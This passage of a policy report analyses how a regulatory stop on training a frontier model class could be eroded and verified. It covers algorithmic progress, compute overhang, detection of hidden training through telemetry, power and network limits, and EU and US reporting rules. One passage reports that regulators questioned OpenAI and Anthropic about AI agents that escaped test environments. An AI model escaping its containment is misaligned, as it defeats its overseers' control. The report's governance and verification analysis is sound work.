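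The threefold rate comes from the study of 2012 to 2023 that Scher and Thiergart and many others cite. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

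Here k measures how much capability improves with added compute when the method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated k as 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k, which differed between the three families. Allowing for this, they put the yearly factor between 1 and 50.

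MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures. It tracks the compute that the most efficient model needed to reach an ability other models already had, using data from 2023 to 2025 and including post-training. Across capability levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a true figure between 2 and 200.

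| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^25 FLOP run to match an earlier 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| The earlier study of 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| MIRI's forecast | 20-fold (range 2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |
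| MIRI's weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all about 3- or 4-fold a year. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong thought threefold was too low but the highest figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and test questions leak into training data.

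A cap weakens as small permitted models catch up with older large ones, and MIRI's measure comes closest to capturing how fast that happens. But part of that speed probably comes from distillation and from methods that laboratories first proved in larger models. If a stop applied to the whole industry, laboratories would have no new, stronger models to learn from, and catching up would presumably slow down. If only one laboratory stopped, the higher rates would be more realistic.

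Ho and colleagues also give the best available estimate of how much a cap on training runs would slow the frontier. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute were fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A one-year freeze in the size of training runs would therefore reduce progress by about 0.25 units, which is about five and a half months of progress at the normal rate. Across their range, the delay would be between about one and ten months.

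The delay would be longer than this estimate if Gundlach and colleagues are right that methods improve partly because training runs grow, since a freeze would then slow the methods too. It would be shorter if AI systems speed up research. If they doubled its speed, for example, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the cap would erode in half the time.

Outsiders might not notice such an acceleration quickly. In simulations under realistic conditions, Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect when progress had doubled in pace, but it raised false alarms in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. The method relies on the test scores of known models, so it would work less well if laboratories kept their best models private during a stop.

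### When the stop ends

A stop may also delay progress only temporarily, if laboratories catch up once it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the usual benchmark, compares two simple models of a one-year stop. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so capabilities stay a year behind where they would have been. In the second, laboratories quickly return to the path they would have followed, so the stop gains a year but an abrupt jump in capabilities follows. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but cannot say where.

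An abrupt jump in capability could be worse than steady progress because researchers and governments would have less time with each generation of models before the next arrived. AI Impacts considers time most valuable just before models become very dangerous, when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A larger fleet could also run more copies of a new model from its first day.

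The jump is possible because of compute overhang, the unused capacity to train larger models that accumulates during a stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a laboratory's 100 racks were running RL on Q before the stop, and that the total performance of its hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. After a one-year stop, the laboratory would have the equivalent of 250 of its original racks. The table shows the case in which it devotes all this hardware to one new run on the day the stop ends.

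| After one year | Fleet-wide stop | Stop on Q's class, with freed racks moved to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, in original equivalents | 250 | 250 |
| Serving customers | 0 | 148 |
| Available for one run | 250 | 102 |
| Size compared with the earlier run | 25 times | 10 times |
| Improvement in methods | None | 3-fold |
| Size, allowing for better methods | 25 times | 31 times |

A fleet-wide stop leaves the larger hardware overhang, because all the chips are idle when it ends and no customers would object to losing them. But a narrower stop lets research continue, so the laboratory can apply a year of better methods to its first large run. With these numbers, the two stops leave similar capacity to catch up. If methods improved only twofold, the fleet-wide stop would leave more, at 25 times against 20.

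Both totals are extreme, since a laboratory needs chips for experiments and will want to restore its revenue. If it again used a tenth of its racks for the run, the new run would be 2.5 times as large after either stop, or 7.5 times counting the better methods in the second case. The fleet-wide figures also assume that the laboratory keeps buying chips for a year without income from customers, which it could do only with existing contracts and patient investors. If it stopped buying chips when the revenue stopped, it would still have 100 racks, and the largest possible run would be 10 times the size of the earlier one.

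During a class stop, the laboratory can also stockpile training data by using permitted models to write proofs and programs, testing them, and keeping the best. By the standard approximations that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. If generation and training used the chips equally well, 25 racks could therefore generate in one month enough data to occupy them for three months of training a model of the same size. In practice, the laboratory would discard most of that data. A fleet-wide stop prevents further stockpiling, but a laboratory with advance warning could generate the data before the stop begins.

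### What would slow the catching up

Even without a stop, chips can accumulate faster than laboratories use them for larger training runs. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while the training compute of the best models grew slowly, and warned that scaling "could come back with a vengeance". In the same period, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. The estimate came from Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who did not expect such a run before 2027. A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 25% utilisation could now perform that much computation in about four weeks if it did nothing else.

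Chips alone do not make such a run worthwhile. Laboratories test their methods at several sizes before they commit to a large run. AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the laboratory has done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, and a stop prevents that practice. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not have quickly applied its new RL methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, because it would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data. Text is also limited. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens worldwide, of which leading models already used around 15 trillion in early 2025.

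Staff are harder to keep in reserve than chips. During a long fleet-wide stop, researchers would have few experiments to run and some would leave. A successful laboratory attracts researchers, attracts investment and uses its own models to speed up its work, and a stop weakens all three. AI Impacts concludes that a full catch-up is therefore less realistic than the simple model implies. A class stop disrupts these activities less, so the laboratory would probably recover faster.

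Governments can also control how a stop ends. The worst jump would follow a sudden end, when a law expires, a court strikes it down or a government panics over a foreign rival. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or a transition to safety audits of large runs. If a regulator let the permitted size of a run triple every six months, the 25-fold jump in the table would be spread over about a year and a half. This works only if the regulator can still enforce the ceiling after political pressure to lift it has built up.

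Restricting the chip supply would keep some of the overhang from forming. Barnett argues in his 2026 paper that governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. A government that halted deliveries during a one-year stop would prevent the 2.5-fold growth in the example but leave the 100 racks already in place. Halting deliveries would also cost chipmakers a lot of money, and laboratories in other countries might buy the chips instead.

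### What matters within weeks and what takes a year

How much the freed chips undermine a stop depends mainly on how long it lasts.

| Route | When it could matter | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More inference per task | Within days | Plateaus, and the cost of every extra answer |
| Distillation | Within days or weeks | Needs a permitted teacher that is better than the student |
| RL on an older model | Within weeks to months | Good tasks, reliable graders and the ceiling of the method |
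| Small experiments | Modestly within months, greatly over a year or more | Confirmation at scale, and staff |
| AI systems doing research | Depends on the model, and could shorten the times above | Chips for experiments, and the systems' research ability |
| Overhang | After a stop of a year or more | Chip deliveries, data and how suddenly the stop ends |

During a six-week stop, better methods would reduce the compute needed for a given ability by about 12% if that compute falls threefold a year, and by 29% if it falls twentyfold. A regulator could allow for either with a small margin below the threshold. The faster routes are a greater concern in a stop this short, but an order covering Q and everything derived from it would block RL on Q and distillation from it. The laboratory could still improve its older models and run them for longer. If those models were already close to the ability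 that prompted the stop, this might create a new danger, and they would need testing too. Otherwise, reusing the freed chips doesn't defeat a short stop meant to repair Q's safeguards.

During a two-year stop meant to hold back capabilities, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 9-fold at the threefold annual rate, 36-fold at the sixfold rate and 400-fold at the twentyfold rate. A fixed threshold is unlikely to remain useful across that range. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and the evidence on algorithmic progress supports him. A stop on Q's class alone would still gain some time, perhaps about half its length if Ho and colleagues' central estimate holds. A government that needed the full two years would also have to limit the 35 racks of experiments and the AI systems that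 help to run them.

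## Whether an inspector can tell what a cluster is doing

To limit those 35 racks, somebody has to know what they are computing. A rack that runs an experiment for Q's successor looks the same from outside as one that translates documents for a customer, so narrower orders are harder to check. If every chip must be off, the inspector only has to check that the chips draw no power. If chips may run models but not train them, the inspector has to distinguish running from training. If the order covers only Q's class, the inspector also has to identify the model, even though two models of the same design need nearly the same calculations.

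Even a check on electricity use works best when the chips' power has been cut. In measurements described below, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, compared with about 370 at full load. Across 100,000 idle chips, that 33-watt difference could add up to 3.3 megawatts, about the extra power that 11,000 chips would draw if they went from idle to full load. A fleet-wide stop would therefore lose much of its advantage in verification if it only required the laboratory to leave its chips idle.

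### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Where the inspector gets it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A meter on the supply to a rack or building | Whether chips are working; the rhythm of a large training run | Says little about which model or how much computation |
| Chip telemetry | Counters built into each chip | Whether that chip is training a model | The operator's software reports the readings |
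| Supply current | A probe around a chip's power cables | Whether the chip is training, or doing work that the operator did not declare | Needs physical access, and a probe for every chip |
| Network traffic | Equipment between groups of chips | Whether the groups exchange enough data to train together | Misses training inside one group |
| Job records | The laboratory's own systems | Which model a job used, and for whom | The laboratory writes them |
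| Staff testimony | Interviews and whistleblowers | What the work was for | Depends on who knows and who is willing to talk |

The physical signals can reveal training because it includes steps that inference lacks. In inference, a chip passes data forwards through the model. In training, it then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and updates the parameters. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly dips. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results roughly once a second, which makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall. Inference for customers doesn't produce this regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

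### Training or not: the experiments of 2026

The easiest evidence to collect is the telemetry that Nvidia's chips already produce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine measures once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them does not slow the chip or expose a company's code or data. They recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of GPU, some in servers with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.1% of other work as training.

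At that false-alarm rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment in a fleet of 100,000 that were only serving customers. To reduce false alarms, inspectors could wait for repeated flags or require more certainty before each one, but they would then catch some training late or not at all.

A more basic difficulty is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings and checks the monitoring software when it starts. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), such protected counters and trustworthy monitoring firmware do not yet exist. A cloud company could use the method sooner to monitor its tenants, because they do not control the underlying machines.

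An inspector who brings a sensor does not have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later version of the H100, and took ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, and another 680 of training they had deliberately made harder to recognise. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on ordinary recordings of models it had not been trained on. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

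*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a program that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 while it did only permitted work, then set the program to flag anything that looked different. The test covered 62 runs and 23.4 hours, all with the same small model design of 168 million parameters. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between periods of ordinary service, with a median delay of three seconds.

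The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was in real service for only half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half hour, though the test was so short that the true rate could still be about six an hour. That would be far too many to investigate in a fleet of any size.

An alarm in Kimpson's test also means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

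The method needs a complete and honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor flagged nearly all idling as a violation, which inspectors would notice at once. They might not notice forbidden work in the reference, because the monitor could then accept the same work later without raising an alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and regularly run known training to confirm that the alarm still works. Spreading it out matters because in a small exploratory check, references recorded within a few minutes on one day led the monitor to wrongly flag 29% of the same service on other days. A laboratory that serves dozens of models would have to record every one, and Kimpson did not test the method on that many.

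None of these experiments went beyond one server, and a probe for every chip means 100,000 probes for a large cluster. A meter on a building's electricity supply would be far cheaper. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested that idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using 200 simulated five-minute power traces of each kind for every setting. Their program tracks the rhythm of a training run's power use as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

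A false-alarm rate of 1% for every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's evidence into one judgement, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

The researchers based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The study includes no recordings from a working data centre, so its rates are predictions. The program also responds to any regular beat, which some large batches of inference or a training run that the order permits could produce.

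| Study | What the researchers measured | Real or simulated | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Chip telemetry | Real | 1,404 runs on servers of 1 to 8 GPUs | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Supply current | Real | 930 ordinary recordings on one GPU | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Power of a whole facility | Simulated | 200 traces of each kind per setting | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms |
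| Kimpson, November | Supply current | Real | 62 runs on one GPU | All 188 episodes caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

Deliberate disguise lowers detection, in the worst cases to less than half of short recordings. Inspectors can recover much of this loss by training their classifier on disguised examples or by monitoring for longer. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised a disguise every time once they had added examples of it to the training data. Over a simulated day, Kimpson and colleagues still caught 87% of runs under the most effective disguise they found. That disguise would also have nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

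RL is a bigger gap in this evidence, because none of the four studies lists it among its workloads, even though OpenAI's stops in August and September were both largely about RL. A classifier that labelled the chips producing RL attempts "inference" would identify the calculation correctly but miss that it was part of training. The chips that update the parameters should still look like training, though they may be a small part of the cluster. Inspectors could find those chips and still not know that thousands of others were producing attempts for the same training run. They could also miss that AI assistants running on other racks were writing code for Q's successor. A test that separates training from inference therefore suits a ban on pretraining much better than a ban on everything that makes a model more capable.

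### How much computation, and for which model

A rule based on FLOP also requires someone to measure how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter might seem to provide the answer:

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

But the energy per operation varies. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. The same energy could therefore support 25 times as many operations in one case as in another. Even within a single common format, the energy per operation varied twofold.

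From these measurements, they calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could have done in that period in the format the operator declared. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip works faster in some other formats. This is a cautious upper limit that may be unreachable, but a schedule they built to test it hid at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and the agreement restricted the operator in several other ways. Most of that precision comes from the inspectors' access to the work, and the meter adds little without it.

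Re-running jobs is part of what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors re-run a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the chips did the work recorded. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Denain and Wu's formula can be rearranged to give the largest run possible with those hours.

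At 25% utilisation, an H100 performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the other 5% could provide 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the European threshold but more than three times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the inspectors would have to account for 98.4% of the chip-hours, or more than 99.9% in a fleet the size of OpenAI's. They would have to keep this up throughout the stop, because a hidden run could continue from one month to the next. Accounting for chip-hours therefore seems workable for high thresholds but very demanding for low ones.

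Job records are also useful because nothing inspectors can measure from outside reveals a job's purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sport to look much the same, in power draw and similar measures, as one answering questions about cybersecurity. They hope that particular models on particular clusters will have recognisable signatures, which would let an inspector approve last year's model and flag everything else. Kimpson's experiment comes closest to testing this, but he used only one design of model, so it provides no evidence that signatures can distinguish one model from another. A fine-tuned version of Q has the same size and structure as Q, so its power draw would probably be almost identical, even if only one of them is safe to use.

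Inspectors need to look inside a cluster to find out which model is on its chips. The simplest way is to read the code and job records, which needs no new technology. A government can demand this of a company under its own laws, but it is a lot to ask of a rival power. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI code could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors with access to it might have to live on site for a time, with restricted communication home.

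Hardware could let an inspector check what a cluster is running without seeing the code. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read, and could in principle confirm that the parameters in use are the ones evaluators tested. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough against a determined state. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof box and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would have to trust whoever made the boxes.

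Laboratory staff may know what a cluster is being used for even when sensors cannot show it. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work, have strong precedents and can test a wide range of claims. An engineer knows whether an experiment is meant for Q's successor, and a large project needs many engineers. Interviews and whistleblowing are therefore a much better check on an organised effort than on a small one. They become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people know what each job is for.

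### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They consider this one of the most promising checks if countries needed one soon, because it works with existing chips and gives inspectors no access to code.

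It relies on the difference between the size of a model and the size of a piece of text. Their example is Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. For most of its pretraining, each group of 128 H100s worked on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups had to combine their proposed changes to all the parameters:

405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = about 810 gigabytes per step

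A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each group had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. A similar group that answers questions needs to transfer only text. Scher and Thiergart's deliberately high estimate for this is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

A limit anywhere in this gap lets text through but slows training. Scher and Thiergart use 125 kilobytes a second in each direction as an example. They also allow for training methods that need 10,000 times less communication than Meta's. Such a method would still need 13.1 megabytes a second, about 100 times the limit, so training across groups would take roughly 100 times as long. Inspectors could check compliance with visits, security cameras and checks on the network equipment, and might have to shield each group to block hidden radio links.

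Work inside a group would run at full speed, so small research projects could continue. At 25% utilisation, 128 H100s would take less than four days to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP, about a year for 10^24 and about a century for 10^26. A group could therefore train the small models used in much safety research, but nothing close to the frontier. Smaller groups could also restrict which models can be run. Llama 3.1 405B at its usual precision does not fit into the memory of eight H100s, so groups of four could not run it efficiently. If Q were much larger than the permitted models, limiting group size could keep it out of use without anyone having to read code.

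The proposed limit would hinder permitted work, though probably to a bearable degree for text. Loading Llama 3.1 into a group would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that restored full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to watch what happened during those periods. Images, audio and video are much larger than text, so some groups might have to work without them or under closer supervision. Permitted research that needs several hundred chips would have to stop or get an exemption.

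Scher and Thiergart warn that the limits would be less effective if training came to consist mostly of running models to generate data, because that data is largely text. RL already works partly like this. The limits would still slow RL, since the chips that generate attempts need fresh copies of the model as it improves, but much less than they would slow pretraining. The limits are also easy to reverse, which suits a temporary stop, but a government that abandoned the agreement could restore the fast connections quickly.

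### Work spread over several providers or sites

An inspector who sees only one data centre may see only part of a job. A developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that each company's share stays below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to structuring in finance, the practice of splitting a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. Banks counter structuring by identifying their customers and sharing information, and the paper proposes that cloud companies do the same.

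Their scheme has four parts:

1. Each provider records the hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use of every job. Providers already collect most of this for billing and maintenance.
2. Each provider verifies who its customers are.
3. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator, under customer codes in place of names.
4. The regulator works out which jobs are training and looks for those that belong together.

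Seferis and Fist would count the scheme as a success even if a hidden run remained possible, as long as evading the scheme stretched the work to three years or more. They assume that a developer wants a frontier model within about 18 months at most, and a model that took three years would be behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

Seferis and Fist base their case on argument and assumptions, without a trial at any provider. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, which was reasonable for runs hosted by a single provider. But a run split across providers needs only part of a frontier cluster from each, and by 2026 many smaller companies, brokers and even AI startups were renting out chips. A regulator could respond by requiring reports of smaller jobs and by including resellers. Providers in other countries are harder to include, and Seferis and Fist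 regard international coordination as the main obstacle.

The scheme also needs each provider to recognise training on its own machines. In the telemetry experiment, Rahman and Tajdari found training across several GPUs in one server easier to recognise than training on a single GPU. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of this multi-GPU training in tests with unfamiliar disguises, because the traffic between the chips gives it more evidence. The result may not hold for training across providers, where there is less traffic and no single company can see all of it.

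Distance between sites used to be a strong protection because training needed so much communication between them. It still is for frontier models, but researchers are reducing the amount of communication needed. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which separate sites trained language models of up to about a billion parameters with around 500 times less communication than usual. Those experiments used only four servers of eight H100s each, and it is uncertain whether the methods would work for a frontier model.

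Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips, not just large buildings. If several sites with 5,000 chips each could together do the work of one large cluster, a rule exempting sites of that size would leave a gap. Following chips from the few factories that make them is also easier than searching for secret data centres. MIRI's plan to monitor even small clusters rests on the same reasoning. Link limits also help if they cover a site's connections to the outside world and are tight enough to still work as methods improve.

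### With and without cooperation

By the end of 2026, what inspectors could verify depended more on how much access they had than on the quality of their instruments.

| Question | Without cooperation | With access to the buildings but not the code | With access to code, records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips off? | Roughly, at large known sites | Yes | Yes |
| Are they training a model? | No | Probably for pretraining, though unproven at full scale; doubtful for RL | Yes, in most cases |
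| How much computation took place? | Only a very loose upper limit | A loose upper limit | Within several per cent, if inspectors can re-run the work |
| Which model, and for what purpose? | No | No, unless its size gives it away | Usually, if the records are honest and staff are free to speak |

A government can give inspectors the access in the last column at its own companies. OpenAI sorted its own jobs one by one in August, so the information exists, and an auditor with an employee's access could check much of it. A government can therefore verify a stop on one model class within its own country today, at least for the large jobs that are hard to keep out of the records. Two rival governments can verify much less. They can check a shutdown, and could soon use link limits and meters to check a ban on large pretraining runs. But until they trust each other with code or have secure hardware,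 they could not check a ban that covered Q but not its successor.

In the hypothetical laboratory, the inspectors' work grows quickly as the stop becomes narrower. Under a complete shutdown, they would not have to read any code. If the order stopped all frontier work, they could put the racks that serve customers behind slow links and examine the jobs on the six racks that do safety research. They would still have to confirm that requests on the customer racks came from customers rather than from researchers working on the next model. If the order stopped only Q's class, the 35 racks of experiments for the successor could also keep training, and inspectors would have to examine the jobs on 41 racks instead of six. That number would rise to 66 if the laboratory moved all the racks freed from Q onto the successor.

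## Reporting and monitoring rules that would make a stop hold

Auditors can check a stop on one model class only if a rule gives them access and requires the laboratory to keep records. Under the laws in force at the end of 2026, regulators learn a lot about particular models but very little about how a laboratory allocates its chips. The best public figures on Anthropic's allocation came from a prospectus it wrote for investors.

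### What Europe can ask and order

The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, has the broadest powers. *Article 52* of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the Act's compute threshold in less than five days, so a developer that decided on a run at short notice could finish it before the notification was due. Moving Q's 25 racks to small experiments for its successor would not require notification.

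Developers must also document each model. The required details, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, include the FLOP used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Totaling these figures across all models would still leave out inference, and probably most experiments.

*Article 91* allows the Commission to demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could perhaps ask for a breakdown of the whole fleet, but each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, so it would have to connect the question to one of the developer's duties. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. That access covers the model, but not necessarily the records of which jobs ran on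 which chips. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) dates the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026 and puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Withdrawing Q would take it away from customers, much as the June order did with Fable 5, but Q's training could continue. The article does not mention halting a training run or directing chips to particular uses. The Commission might argue that a pause in training is a measure to reduce risk, but by November it had not gone beyond requests for information.

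Under the same article, the Commission can also make commitments legally binding if a developer offers them to address a systemic risk. A laboratory that had already decided to pause, as OpenAI had in September, could offer the pause together with regular reports on its chips, and the Commission could enforce both. This works only if the company is willing, but three of the four stops in 2026 were voluntary.

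The Commission's first requests for information were about other matters. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

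On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A laboratory in that position could unintentionally file an inaccurate report on its chips.

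These follow-up questions came 69 to 74 days after the first requests, which is longer than a 60-day stop. A regulator using the same procedure might not receive its second set of answers until the stop was over, so an order has to set its reporting dates in advance.

An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asks European leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use. Ansari found that the European, federal US and British regimes all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

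### What American rules would reveal

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to disclose serious incidents. Moving racks from Q to its successor would not count as an incident, and a transparency report on the successor is due only when the laboratory deploys it. California's whistleblower protections might help if an employee thought the move dangerous enough to report.

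An earlier federal scheme came closer to what a stop needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on the largest training runs and, as Ansari describes it, on clusters with fast networks capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports regular, but the plan lapsed after the order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari thinks the scheme showed that the government could administer such reporting, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies wanted to hide something. The government would have learned where the big clusters were, but not how many of their chips were running experiments for a particular model.

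On 15 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced another data-centre rule, this one on cloud customers. It took effect four days later and led Asian operators to look for American tenants. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

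The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 25% utilisation, that many could perform about 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, which is the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for one training run.

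Two features of the rule would be useful in a stop. It treats data centres that share work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work across linked sites. It also applies to chips after they have been sold and installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes, so reallocating compute can itself require permission.

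But the rule mostly concerns who uses the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes its one exception based on purpose, for systems that only recommend products or content. The rule would probably apply if the hypothetical laboratory rented freed chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company. It would not apply if the laboratory moved chips in Virginia from Q to Q's successor or rented them to an American rival.

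Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and a bill to extend its authority to cloud access has not become law. The agencies were also divided. BIS (2026) describes its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An order directing how a laboratory uses chips in the United States would stretch export law further, so it would be much safer legally if a new statute authorized it.

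Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. That may make a statute more likely, though Amodei's plan would let each company decide how to divide its compute.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to host could fill part of the gap, because someone with an employee's access can look up what the chips are being used for. To expose a reallocation, they would need access to the company's scheduling records and permission to report what they find to the government.

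| Rule or pledge | What outsiders receive | Would it show racks moving from Q to its successor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Notice of a model that meets the condition for systemic risk | Not while the work consists of small experiments |
| EU information requests | Records for each model, and answers to specific questions | Only if the Commission asks, and then slowly |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | No, unless an employee reports it |
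| The revoked 2023 order | Reports on the largest runs and clusters | Only once the successor's training run was large enough |
| The November 2026 Commerce rule | Customer checks at data centres abroad | No, though it covers some rentals to foreign firms |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever access the company grants | Probably, if they can see scheduling records |

### The terms of an order

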